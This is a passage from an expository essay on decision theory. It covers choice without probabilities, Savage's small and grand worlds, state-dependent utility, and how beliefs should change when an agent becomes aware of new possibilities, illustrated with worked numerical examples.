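An agent that, unlike the one discussed so far, has no probabilities can use the Laplace rule, a traditional proposal that gives every state an equal probability and then maximises expected utility. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn, and the agent knows only that the ball will be red or not red. One bet pays 8 if it is red and 2 if not. Another pays 1 if it is red and 7 if not. With a probability of 1/2 for each state, the first bet has an expected utility of 5 and the second 4.

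Splitting "not red" into blue and green gives each of the three colours a weight of 1/3. The first bet is then worth 4 and the second 5, so the ranking reverses. Gustafsson (2022) uses these payoffs in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* to illustrate the standard objection to the Laplace rule. The fault lies in getting probabilities by counting the states in the model, because those probabilities change whenever the model gains a distinction. Expected utility would have given the same answer as before if blue and green had shared the 1/2 that belonged to "not red".

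Gustafsson argues that the objection would rule out every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities, because they all have the same defect. His proof uses three bets, shown here with colours in place of his abstract states.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the agent separates blue from green, the first bet pays 2 on red and 1 otherwise, and the second pays 1 on red and 2 otherwise. The agent has no reason to think either state more likely, so it should be indifferent between them. If splitting a state doesn't change its preferences, it is still indifferent after separating blue from green. It should also be indifferent between the second bet and a third that pays 2 on red or blue and 1 on green, since exchanging red and green turns one into the other. Assuming that indifference is transitive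 and that adding a bet to the list doesn't change how the others compare, the agent must then be indifferent between the first and third bets, even though the third pays more on blue and the same on the other colours.

At least one of these requirements must be given up. The maximin rule, which ranks acts by their worst outcomes, is unaffected by the split, but it treats the first and third bets as equally good because both might pay 1. The leximin rule breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. It correctly ranks the third bet higher than the first, but it is sensitive to the split. It ranks the first two bets equally when there are two states, but ranks the second higher when there are three, because the second then pays 1 in only one state. Ken Binmore, who pressed the objection to the Laplace rule, required only that an act be preferred if it is better in every state, and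 maximin satisfies that. So Gustafsson needs the stronger principle that an act is better if it is better in some state and worse in none. An agent seems to have little reason to reject this principle, since the third bet is no worse than the first in any state.

Gustafsson also considers a test for which states to distinguish. Two outcomes would count as the same if rationality required indifference between them, and two states would count as different if some possible act had different outcomes in them. The test has to cover all possible acts, because if it covered only the available ones, a new option could change the list of states and thereby the ranking of the old options. Blue and green are separate states by this test, since someone could offer a bet on blue. But someone could also offer a bet on almost any other detail, and Gustafsson concedes that the number of states would probably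 become huge. The agent would need something like the grand world before it could assign equal weights to the states.

### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin also allows an agent to replace a gamble with its value. The worst outcome of X is 0, and the worst outcome of the act containing X is the lower of 0 and 4, so the act is worth 0 under either description. Maximin violates the strict-preference part of the independence axiom, because a terrible outcome shared by two gambles can make a better prize in one of them irrelevant. It satisfies the indifference part, which is all that replacement requires.

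Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, extend worst-case choice to agents that choose among descriptions, such as the wording of a contract or a law. It may always be possible to add more detail, and there may be no description that picks out a single outcome. A cautious agent likes description $a$ at least as much as description $b$ if, for every outcome that fits $a$, some outcome that fits $b$ is no better. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking of descriptions has this form exactly when it satisfies two axioms. The first is that a more specific description is never worse than a less specific one. The second is that if two descriptions are each strictly better than a third, then the description "one or the other" is also strictly better than the third.

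For example, suppose an agent values each description by its worst case, and the worst possible apple is worth 1, the worst banana 2 and the worst crisp apple 6. The agent prefers "a banana" to "an apple" but "a crisp apple" to "a banana". Adding detail to a description can therefore reverse a ranking, but it can't lower that description's value. If the original description covered every possibility, the agent never gets less than the value it assigned.

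The first axiom also implies that "a rotten apple" is at least as good as "an apple", which makes sense only for someone who already expects the apple to be rotten. This seems reasonable in the settings Piermont and Pivato have in mind, such as contract negotiations, where an opponent may exploit any vagueness. Elsewhere, maximin is extreme. It ranks a sure 0.1 above an even chance of 10 or 0. A sufficiently detailed model would include some remote disaster under nearly every act, and maximin might then rank nearly all acts equal.

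Easwaran shows that a version of Buchak's rule can give the worst outcome infinite weight and still favour an act that improves on another only in its better outcomes. This removes the ties, but X is then better than a sure 0 and worse than any sure amount above 0. No sure amount is exactly as good as X, so the agent has no single utility to put in its place.

### Different attitudes to different sources of risk

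An agent may also treat equal probabilities differently depending on the events they apply to. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn. If they consider both colours equally likely in each urn, a single attitude to risk can't explain this preference.

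In *Small worlds*, Chew and Sagi (2008) suggest that aversion to unknown probabilities is a difference in risk aversion between small worlds. They extend Savage's term "small world" to mean a self-contained collection of events that the agent can compare with one another. Under weak conditions, the agent's choices within a small world depend only on the prizes and their probabilities, though this may not hold across small worlds. The agent can give red a probability of 1/2 in both urns and be more averse to risks from the second one.

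Source theory (Wakker, 2023) applies a different weighting function to Savage's probabilities for each source of uncertainty. If an agent uses $r(p)=p$ for the first urn and $r(p)=p^2$ for the second, a bet that pays 10 on red is worth 5 with the first urn and 2.5 with the second. A model that describes both bets as "an even chance of 10" has the right probabilities and prizes but omits the urn, which the agent cares about. Someone who studied the agent's bets on each urn separately would find nothing irregular.

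It is less clear how many people choose this way. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ran laboratory experiments to test all the axioms behind subjective expected utility. They found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. But rival theories had more room to improve on expected utility when the probabilities were unknown, and people differed considerably in which theory fitted their choices.

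### An argument for expected utility?

The reversal over X doesn't show that risk-weighted utility is irrational. The requirement that an agent always be able to replace a gamble with an equally good sure outcome is the indifference part of the independence axiom, which Buchak rejects. Someone who finds Allais's preferences reasonable will see no reason to accept that requirement, and an agent that knew all the final outcomes could follow Buchak's rule without contradicting itself.

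For agents that can't know them, the reversal is a practical limit, and Thoma and Weisberg use it to argue for expected utility anyway. Buchak accepts that, on some plausible assumptions, her rule and expected utility recommend much the same choices in the grand world. Expected utility gives the same answers in a small world as in the grand one. So even someone who believes in Buchak's rule may get closer to its grand-world answers by maximising expected utility over coarse outcomes than by applying the rule to those outcomes.

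For example, an agent with $r(p)=p^2$ and utility equal to money refuses an even chance of winning \$11 or losing \$10 when it evaluates the bet on its own, because the bet is then worth −10 + 0.25 × 21 = −4.75. But the theorem of Mu and colleagues covers rank-dependent rules like this one, so the agent should accept under the same rule once it includes its other wealth, if that wealth is uncertain enough and independent of the bet. An expected-utility agent with the same utility function values the bet at 0.50 and accepts it without needing to consider its other wealth. In a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a group of wealthy bank clients said they would refuse a bet fifty times as large, which suggests that they judged it in isolation.

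An agent could reasonably settle for this approximation. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports Joyce's view that using a small world is rational to the extent that the agent is justified in expecting it to give the same solution as the grand world. Thoma suggests that a solution close to the grand-world one may also be good enough if it saves deliberation.

The approximation is poor when a gamble is large compared with the agent's other risks. If 0, 4 and 10 are final outcomes and nothing else is uncertain, the act containing X has an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected utility maximizer would prefer it to a sure 2.75. An agent that accepts Buchak's rule should take the sure 2.75, but it can only discover this by considering the possible outcomes within X.

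## Whether there are grand-world preferences to agree with

The comparisons so far assumed that an agent has preferences about the grand world. If it doesn't, its small-world choices have nothing to agree with. Savage did not rule this out, because he never defined the grand world and found no way to check whether the two agree without taking the grand world too seriously. Some of his critics argue that choices can't reveal everything his test refers to, and others argue that people have no grand-world preferences.

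### Outcomes that can't occur in every state

Savage's theory requires outcomes whose worth doesn't depend on the state in which they occur. The convertible isn't such an outcome, since it was worth 3 in a warm summer and 1 in a cold one. Describing outcomes more fully, for example as "a convertible in a warm summer", would fix this but conflict with Savage's proof. Savage ranks outcomes by how the agent ranks constant acts, each of which delivers the same outcome in every state, and no act can deliver a convertible in a warm summer when the summer is cold.

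Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who chooses to go to a nearby city by plane rather than by train, then learns at the airport that the airline has cancelled the flight. If the flight runs, the outcome is something like "arrived by plane at noon". A constant act with this outcome would have to produce it even when there is no flight. Peter Fishburn, one of the first to see the problem, noted that two states might have no possible outcomes in common, in which case there could be no constant acts.

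So a coarse outcome has no fixed worth, and a fully described one can't occur in every state. Savage tried to avoid both problems by describing outcomes as experiences. Modica (1991) gives the example of "getting pleasantly wet" in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*. This can result from a cold shower in hot weather or a hot shower in cold weather, so the description needn't mention the weather.

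This doesn't work if the person cares about the state itself. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and that \$100 would be worth 1 to him if she lives but only 0.25 if she dies. A bet that pays \$100 if she lives is worth 0.5 to him, while the same bet on a fair coin is worth about 0.31. Someone who watched him bet would conclude that he gives her an 80% chance. To apply Savage's theory, the man would need an outcome that is equally good whether she lives or dies.

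Savage replied that he could contemplate the woman dying in the medical sense and yet being restored to her husband in good health. He granted that "make believe is certainly involved" and that it is extremely difficult to do to the required extent, but he still thought it a helpful goal (Kim 2012, *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*). Although he used the grand world as his standard, he also admitted that the outcomes he had described to Aumann weren't final. "An ultimate analysis might seem desirable, but probably it does not exist", he wrote, in a passage Modica quotes.

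Gaifman and Liu object to requiring an agent to evaluate physical impossibilities and weigh them on a par with everyday situations, because nobody has any use for that ability. They accept an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, because it only does better what people already do.

They prove that Savage's theory can do without most of this. Two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. Every outcome that some act brings about with positive probability then has a utility, and expected utility determines the agent's ranking of all acts with finitely many outcomes.

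An example shows why two constant acts can be enough. Suppose the traveller could instead spend the day at home, either alone, which he values at 0, or with a friend, which he values at 10. Both are possible whether or not the flight runs, and he thinks it will run with probability 0.8. One act gives him the arrival by plane if the flight runs and a day alone if it doesn't. Another gives him the day with his friend in some of the cases where the flight runs, and a day alone in all others. If he is indifferent between the two acts when those cases have a total probability of 0.6, arriving by plane must be worth 0.6 × 10 / 0.8 = 7.5 to him, and he can reach this value without considering what it would be like to arrive on a cancelled flight.

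The theorem doesn't cover acts with infinitely many outcomes, but Gaifman and Liu reasonably reply that people choose among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes. Some agents may lack even two constant acts. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) studies agents with so few acts that Savage's method of proof can't be used. The utility of outcomes then has to come from somewhere other than the ranking of acts, for example from an employer who judges an employee's choices by their results, and an explicit test is needed to show whether that utility is compatible with the ranking.

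Grand-world preferences therefore don't have to include preferences about impossible acts. But each of the traveller's two days at home must be worth the same to him in every state. If he would enjoy his friend's company more after a cancelled flight, his bets will misrepresent his probabilities, just as the bets on the convertible did.

### Why choices can't settle the probabilities

Savage's theorem says that only one probability fits the agent's preferences. This holds only if the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. Without that assumption, we can choose any positive factor $k(s)$ for each state, multiply the utilities in that state by it and divide the state's probability by it:

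$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))=\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{k(s)}\;\big[k(s)\,u(f(s))\big]$$

Every act keeps its value. If the new weights $p(s)/k(s)$ don't add up to 1, we can divide them all by their total. This divides every act's value by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

The convertible buyer's case shows how much freedom this leaves. Any given ticket she could hold, whether it pays a car or cash, has the same value in every row below.

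| Probability of a warm summer | Convertible: warm, cold | Cash: warm, cold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| 2/3 | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.6, 1.8 |

The cash has a constant value in the first row, the car does in the last row, and neither does in the middle row. A ticket for the convertible in a warm summer is worth 1.2 in all three rows. None of her choices can show which row is correct.

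Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same point with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs. An agent is indifferent among three bets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state, it must consider the states equally likely. But we can equally well describe the bets as paying 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is instead worth the same in every state, and utility is proportional to the number of yen, the probabilities must be about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The agent's choices give no reason to favor one assumption over the other.

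Savage's postulates P3 and P4 are meant to make the worth of outcomes independent of the state, but they can't rule this out, because they only restrict the ranking of acts, and the ranking is the same under every description. Baccelli (2021) draws out the consequences in *Expected Utility in 3D*. For any agent that satisfies the postulates, there is a description of its choices on which it considers all states equally likely (if there are finitely many). Two people who bet differently on the weather could therefore assign the same probabilities to the weather and have different tastes. Even an event that seems to have a probability of zero may have a positive one, if the agent doesn't care what it gets when the event occurs. Stricter postulates of the same kind wouldn't help, because the assumption of state-independent utility is "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts",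 as Seidenfeld and his co-authors put it (quoted in Baccelli).

This affects Savage's test, which compares $Q$, the probability inferred from the agent's bets in the small world, with $P$, its probability in the grand world. If $P$ also comes from choices, it is only the probability that results from assuming that grand-world outcomes have a fixed worth. An observer who knew every choice the agent would make in both worlds still couldn't tell whether $P$ or $Q$ was the agent's opinion, so choices alone don't determine whether the probabilities agree.

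All these descriptions produce the same ranking of acts, so agreement in that ranking is unaffected. Agreement in utilities is partly affected. Baccelli points out that if an agent satisfies Savage's postulates, multiplying its utilities in a state by a positive factor doesn't change which outcomes are better in that state, or which differences between them are larger. The agent's choices therefore reveal nearly everything decision theorists usually want to know about its desires, but very little about its beliefs.

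More information would settle the probabilities. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) considers an agent that can also compare outcomes conditional on different events. For example, the buyer would say whether she prefers a convertible given a warm summer to a convertible given a cold one. If these comparisons satisfy a condition adapted from rules for combining several people's preferences, they yield both a probability and a utility that may vary with the state. But nobody can offer her a choice between summers, so the evidence has to come from what she says or thinks, not from what she chooses. Savage's condition for a microcosm is meaningful to someone who, like Joyce, accepts that agents have degrees of confidence apart from their choices, but someone who defines probability by betting must stipulate which outcomes are worth the same in every state before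 the condition means anything.

### Preferences made for the occasion

The problem of state-dependent utility concerns how to describe an agent's preferences, but the statistician Glenn Shafer questioned whether those preferences already exist to be described. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argued that people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small world itself when they analyse a problem. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the person's problem with that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The comparison is not always convincing, and sometimes a different argument is more convincing.

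On this view, Jones has no existing preferences from which to calculate a value of 8 for the convertible. He thinks of the holiday, decides that the car would be worth 12 with it and 4 without it, and so arrives at 8. If he had thought about repair bills instead, he would have constructed something else. Savage's theorem that a coarse outcome's utility equals its average worth in the grand world would then not apply, because that average doesn't exist before the analysis. "Agreement" could only mean that the analogy with the gambler is good, or that several small worlds built for the same problem favour the same act.

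Shafer also proposed an alternative theory of decision that replaces utilities with goals (Denœux, 2019). He wrote it in the early 1980s and left it unpublished for decades, according to Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*.

Defenders of Savage usually say that the postulates are a standard for correcting preferences, so it doesn't matter how people actually form them. Savage himself used the postulates this way, changing his answers to the choices about \$1 million and \$5 million after Allais showed him that they were inconsistent. Shafer rejected this defence, arguing that Savage's case for the postulates itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. The defence does show that a person can construct preferences and still have reason to make them consistent. But there are usually many ways to remove an inconsistency. Someone with Allais's preferences, for example,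 can give up either of them. So two people who start with the same confused opinions, or even one person on two occasions, can apply the postulates and end up with different preferences.

The states may be constructed too. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent that has two options and can't rank them. A theorist can represent this with two states and two outcomes, where the first option gives the better outcome in one state and the second gives it in the other. If the agent has a set of probabilities, some favouring one state and some the other, neither option is ranked higher. The agent may never have thought of anything that corresponds to these states, so it would make little sense to ask whether they match the states of its grand world.

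In *States of nature and the nature of states* (2017), Karni derives states from acts and observable outcomes. In the omelette problem, breaking the egg into the bowl has two observable outcomes, breaking it into the saucer has two, and throwing it away has one. A state specifies what each act would lead to, so there are four states. In two of them, the egg would turn out good if broken into one container but rotten if broken into the other. If the husband thinks that inspection never fails, he can discard those two, leaving Savage's "good" and "rotten".

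The same method works for all acts together or for one decision at a time. Karni notes that building a single grand world forces an agent's beliefs to be consistent across decisions, while building a small world for each decision doesn't. On Shafer's view, this consistency can serve as a form of agreement that doesn't need grand-world preferences. An agent whose small worlds give inconsistent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. If it uses a probability of 3/4 for the holiday in one decision and 1/2 in another, it may pay \$0.74 for a bet that wins \$1 if the holiday happens, and sell the same bet for \$0.51. It then loses \$0.23 whether or not the holiday happens.

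### Carl and the mountain

Kim argues more directly that people have no grand-world preferences. To rank acts in the grand world, someone would have to consider complete descriptions of the world's past, present and future. No one can think a thought that complex, and no one can have a belief or desire about something they can't think of. So there are no grand-world preferences that could be required to be consistent. Kim compares this to asking someone which of two sounds is more pleasant when both are too high for them to hear.

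Kim concludes that every model simple enough for a person to grasp is unstable, so a modest model cannot include everything relevant. In his terms, a model is weakly stable if no refinement changes its ranking of acts, and strongly stable if no refinement changes its probabilities or utilities either. His example is Carl, who has inherited enough money to go snorkelling in the Maldives but not enough to climb Everest. Carl could invest the money and go to Everest if the investment succeeds, and at first he prefers to invest. Then he asks himself whether he would reach the summit, realises that he would hate to fail, and prefers the Maldives. After that he might think about frostbite, or about running into financial trouble and needing the money.

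Kim also argues that Carl couldn't build up grand-world preferences from simpler ones. The probability that two things are both true depends on how they are related as well as on how likely each is, so every combination may need a new judgement. He thinks Carl's problem differs from chess, which has a best strategy even though nobody can calculate it, because there is no standard that would make one of Carl's choices best.

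This argument proves less than Kim claims. Carl can refer to an act as "investing the money" and prefer it without describing everything that might follow from it. Jeffrey's theory allows this, since even a very coarse proposition can have a desirability. Kim's argument does work against Savage's version, in which the agent starts with a probability for events made up of complete states.

Another possible explanation for Carl's change of mind is that he made a bad estimate of something he already cared about. Suppose the investment has a 60% chance of success, the Maldives are worth 4 to him, and he values a trip to Everest at 8. Investing is then worth 4.8. He later decides that reaching the summit would be worth 10 and failing −4, with even chances of each, so the trip is worth 3 and investing only 1.8. If he had valued the trip at 3 from the beginning, asking about the summit wouldn't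 have changed his choice. Or he may have had no attitude to failure until he thought of it, as Kim believes. The reversal fits both explanations, so it can't show that there was no preference to discover.

Kim's own solution makes preferences relative to a goal, which determines what is relevant to a decision. Carl's choice is rational if it would stay the same under any refinement of his model that matters to his goal. This is still a kind of agreement between coarser and finer models, but it covers only what is relevant to the goal. If Carl would choose the Maldives with one goal and Everest with another, nothing beyond those goals makes either choice the correct one.

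### Considering every surprise in advance

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that Savage never intended his theory for the grand world. For him, a small world is one in which a person can consider every possible surprise before choosing. She imagines each way events could unfold and asks herself what she would then believe. Her answers will be inconsistent at first, so she adjusts them until they fit together, giving more weight to those she is more confident in and adding any new possibilities that occur to her. A single set of initial probabilities then summarises all her answers, and when something happens she only has to look up what she already decided to believe.

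This reverses the usual picture, in which an agent starts with probabilities and calculates what to believe later. It also explains why Savage could call it rational to stick to one's plans. Someone who has already considered an event has no reason to change her mind when it occurs, though she may have a good reason if she hasn't considered it. Binmore thinks most of science and much of economics involve events that people haven't considered beforehand, and gives the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example. He argues that consistency isn't clearly a virtue in such large worlds. Physicists keep using both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

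If Binmore is right, agreement is guaranteed wherever the theory applies, because the person has already taken every relevant refinement into account. But the theory then applies to very little beyond cases like a lottery drum or a simple card game. It doesn't apply to Jones, because he can't list everything that might affect what a car is worth to him.

The procedure also leaves a gap that Savage's test was meant to fill. As Binmore stresses, making opinions consistent doesn't make them accurate. It also doesn't separate opinions from tastes. If the woman who wants a convertible considers only how she would bet to win the car, she can reach a consistent probability of 2/3 for a warm summer. She could notice the problem only if she also considered cash prizes.

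### When more detail rightly changes a choice

For Savage, the values of a small world's outcomes already include everything the small world leaves out, so adding any of it explicitly can't change the decision. The computer scientist Ronald Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, considers it a fact of life that such additions do change decisions. He treats each analysis of a decision as an argument for an act. A later argument that takes more into account can defeat the first, and a third can defeat the second and reinstate the first.

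Loui's example is a choice between renting an Alfa Romeo and renting an economy car on a work trip. There is a 0.4 chance that his department will reimburse him. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving the Alfa, he assigns it a utility of 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so the Alfa is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. The economy car is worth 2, so he should rent the Alfa. Then he remembers that the head of his department will be displeased. The utilities fall to 8 and −4, which makes the Alfa worth 0.8, so he should rent the economy car.

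Savage would say that the first analysis was mistaken, because the 10 and the −1 should already have included an average over what the head of department might do. Loui replies that the first numbers were reasons based on what he had considered, not averages over what he had left out, and that they were good enough to act on if he had run out of time. If he is right, there is no final analysis for a choice to match. Agreement is then a relation between one analysis and the next, and a choice is justified as long as no available argument defeats it.

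Critics might object that such an agent could commit itself to two incompatible acts at different stages of its thinking, and so be certain to lose money, like the agent with two probabilities for one holiday. Loui thinks this is harmless, because nobody already committed to the first act would take the second. That is true of someone who remembers the first act and sees the connection. But some of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants missed such a connection between two decisions on the same sheet of paper. Loui's model doesn't include simultaneous decisions, and his reply doesn't protect an agent that considers each one separately.

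An agent may also suspect that its model leaves something out without knowing what. Modica represents this by distinguishing an outcome from the constant act that seems to guarantee it. Savage treats them as equally good. Modica's agent doesn't, because an act that leads to the same outcome in every state it has thought of might still lead to something else. A good outcome is therefore better than the act that seems to guarantee it, and a bad outcome is worse than the corresponding act. In his model there is a middle outcome $m$ that is exactly as good as its constant act, and for every other outcome $x$

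$$u(x)-u(m)=\alpha(x)\,\big(v(x)-v(m)\big)$$

where $v$ is the value of the outcome itself, $u$ is the value of its constant act and $\alpha(x)$ is between 0 and 1. Modica interprets $\alpha$ as the agent's trust in its model. If $m$ is worth 5 and the trust is 0.8 throughout, then an act that seems certain to yield 10 is worth 9, and one that seems certain to yield 0 is worth 1.

This agent can doubt its small world without having any preferences about the grand world, so Modica drops Savage's question of how the two are related. But if $\alpha$ is the same for every outcome, the doubt doesn't affect the agent's choices among acts in the model, because it shrinks all their values towards 5 in the same proportion. For doubt to change those choices, the agent would have to trust its model more about some outcomes than others, and it can't learn which from the model.

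### An estimate of a fuller judgement

Joyce holds that there is a grand-world preference for a small-world choice to agree with, although the agent hasn't worked it out. An agent that prefers an act in its small world commits itself to an estimate that it would also prefer the act if it considered everything. It can make this estimate without surveying the grand world, just as a shopper can estimate the total of a long bill without adding it up.

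It is hard to see how an agent could reject this commitment altogether. Suppose Jones says, "I am buying the convertible, but I expect a minute's thought about insurance would convince me to buy the sedan." If he has a minute to spare, he should either think about insurance or buy the sedan. If thinking would take too much time or effort, he may reasonably skip it, but he still has no reason to buy the car he expects to like less.

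The commitment has to concern how much better one act would be, and not only which act would probably be better. Suppose Jones thinks there is a 70% chance that full consideration would favour the convertible by 2, and a 30% chance that it would favour the sedan by 6. The convertible's expected advantage is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so he should buy the sedan, even though full consideration would probably favour the convertible. If it would favour the sedan by only 4, the convertible's expected advantage is +0.2, and he should buy the convertible despite a 30% chance that his choice disagrees with his fully considered preference.

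Joyce's view is therefore compatible with much of what Loui describes. Suppose that before remembering the head of his department, Loui thought further reflection was equally likely to raise the value of the Alfa by 2.6 or to lower it by 2.6. His estimate of 3.4 was then reasonable, and so was changing his mind when the value fell to 0.8. The commitment rules out only revisions that the agent could have predicted. If Loui knew that further reflection nearly always lowers the value he assigns to expensive cars, he should have reduced the 3.4 before he remembered the head of his department.

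Shafer's view raises a more serious difficulty. If people construct their preferences, the result may depend on where they start, whereas the bill in the example has the same total whether or not the shopper adds it up. Carl might come to value adventure above success if he thought first about the climb, but the reverse if he thought first about failing. He would then have no single preference "with everything considered" for him to estimate.

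A weaker commitment avoids this problem. Carl shouldn't choose an act if he expects, on balance, that the further thinking he might actually do would make it look worse than another. For this he needs an opinion about the next refinements of his model, but not about a final model. Shafer and Loui could both accept this commitment, and it lets Carl check his estimates against experience. If his plans for exotic trips have lost 3 points on average whenever he looked into them, he can subtract 3 from the next one. That would have lowered the trip to Everest to 5 and made investing worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, less than the Maldives, before he had thought about the summit. But his record covers only the kinds of detail he has added before, and the next detail may be of a different kind.

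## How beliefs and values change when the model gains detail

Carl's plans kept changing because he kept thinking of possibilities that his model didn't contain, and each time he needed probabilities and utilities for them. Decision theory has a standard rule for updating when someone learns that a known possibility is true, but the rule doesn't cover discovering a new one. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules for such discoveries, mostly for how probabilities should change.

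### Learning and discovering

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of someone deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She doesn't know which film is on. She expects it to be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Suppose she has these probabilities:

| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.2 | 0.1 |
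| German | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If she learns that the film is a thriller, she rules out the second column and scales up the probabilities in the first until they add up to 1. The film is then French with probability 1/3 and German with probability 2/3. This is conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule, and it keeps the German thriller twice as likely as the French one.

Awareness growth is different because it splits or adds possibilities without ruling any out. She might realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, which splits each of her four possibilities in two. Or she might realise that the film could be a drama, which adds possibilities she had left out. Philosophers call the first kind refinement and the second expansion.

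She can't use conditionalisation in either case, because she had no probability for "drama" or "hard to follow". Having no probability for an event differs from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives dramas a probability of zero would bet everything she owns that the film isn't one. Someone who has never thought of dramas has no opinion about "not a drama" either.

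Grant and Quiggin found conditions under which an agent can keep its earlier choices after a discovery. When those conditions fail, the agent has to work out new probabilities and utilities and choose again.

### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for this comes from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If $P$ is the agent's old probability and $P^+$ its new one, then for any two old states $A$ and $B$ that it considered possible,

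$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The cinemagoer gave thrillers 0.6 and comedies 0.4. If she now gives dramas 0.25, she has 0.75 left to share between the other two in the ratio 3 to 2, so thrillers get 0.45 and comedies 0.30. The rule gets its name because conditionalisation undoes it. If she later learns that the film isn't a drama, she returns to 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Suppose one bet pays 2 units of utility if the film is a thriller and another pays 3 if it is a comedy. Each is worth 1.2 to her, so she is indifferent between them. When she thinks of dramas, she sees that neither bet pays if the film is a drama. One of their axioms requires her to remain indifferent, because the bets still differ only for thrillers and comedies. Therefore $2P^+(\text{thriller})=3P^+(\text{comedy})$, so the ratio of the two probabilities is still 3 to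 2.

This argument assumes that the prizes are still worth 2 and 3. A second axiom guarantees this by requiring the agent to rank gambles with known probabilities the same way before and after the discovery. Schipper mentions an experiment of his own that failed to refute this assumption, but the participants became aware only of extra prizes in some lotteries, which is a very mild discovery.

Karni and Vierø build states from acts and outcomes, as Karni did for the omelette, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five states, for a total of nine. Their example is Columbus, who could have considered drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four original states in two, for a total of eight. Because the split adds no possibilities outside the original states, each one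 keeps its total probability, which the agent divides between its two halves.

The rule doesn't determine how likely the new possibilities are. The cinemagoer could give dramas 0.5 instead of 0.25, with 0.3 for thrillers and 0.2 for comedies, and still follow it. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. In Savage's theory those come from the agent's preferences, and the probabilities of new events can come from its preferences after the discovery. This is a fair reply, but it means that the old model alone can't supply the new probabilities. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) narrows the choice with an additional assumption. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalises the original theorem and lets a discovery rule out some of the old states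 as well.

### When naming an event makes it seem likelier

People often assign an event a different total probability when they split it into smaller events. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) cites an experiment in which car mechanics judged why a car wouldn't start. The probability they gave to a fault in one part depended on whether the list of possible causes mentioned that part's components separately.

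Ahn and Ergin model such an agent by giving every event $E$ a weight $\nu(E)$. When someone presents the agent with a list of events that covers all the possibilities, the agent divides each weight by the total:

$$P(E_i)=\frac{\nu(E_i)}{\sum_j \nu(E_j)}$$

The weights of two parts don't have to add up to the weight of the whole. Suppose a woman buying health insurance gives "surgery" a weight of 2 and "no surgery" a weight of 8, so surgery has a probability of 0.2. A second brochure lists "laminotomy", a back operation, separately from "other surgery". If she gives laminotomy a weight of 1 and other surgery a weight of 2, and keeps the weight of 8 for no surgery, the probability of surgery rises to 3/11, or about 0.27. If she cares only about average payments, a policy that pays \$500 for any operation is now worth about \$136 to her instead of \$100.

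In this model, events that aren't split keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism, but the probability of a split event can rise or fall. If every event has the same weight, the model becomes the Laplace rule. Ahn and Ergin use this rule to explain a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought the probability of at least one head in two coin tosses was 2/3. He had listed three cases (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads) and treated them as equally likely. Splitting the first case by the result of the second toss would have given him the correct answer, 3/4.

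Whether the woman should raise her probability of surgery after reading the word "laminotomy" depends on how she arrived at her original 0.2, which we can't tell from the number alone. If she added up the operations she could think of, she left out laminotomies and her estimate was too low. If she used hospital statistics on all operations, reading the word gives her no reason to change it.

### Two cases with the same structure

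Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, makes a similar point against reverse Bayesianism with two examples. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

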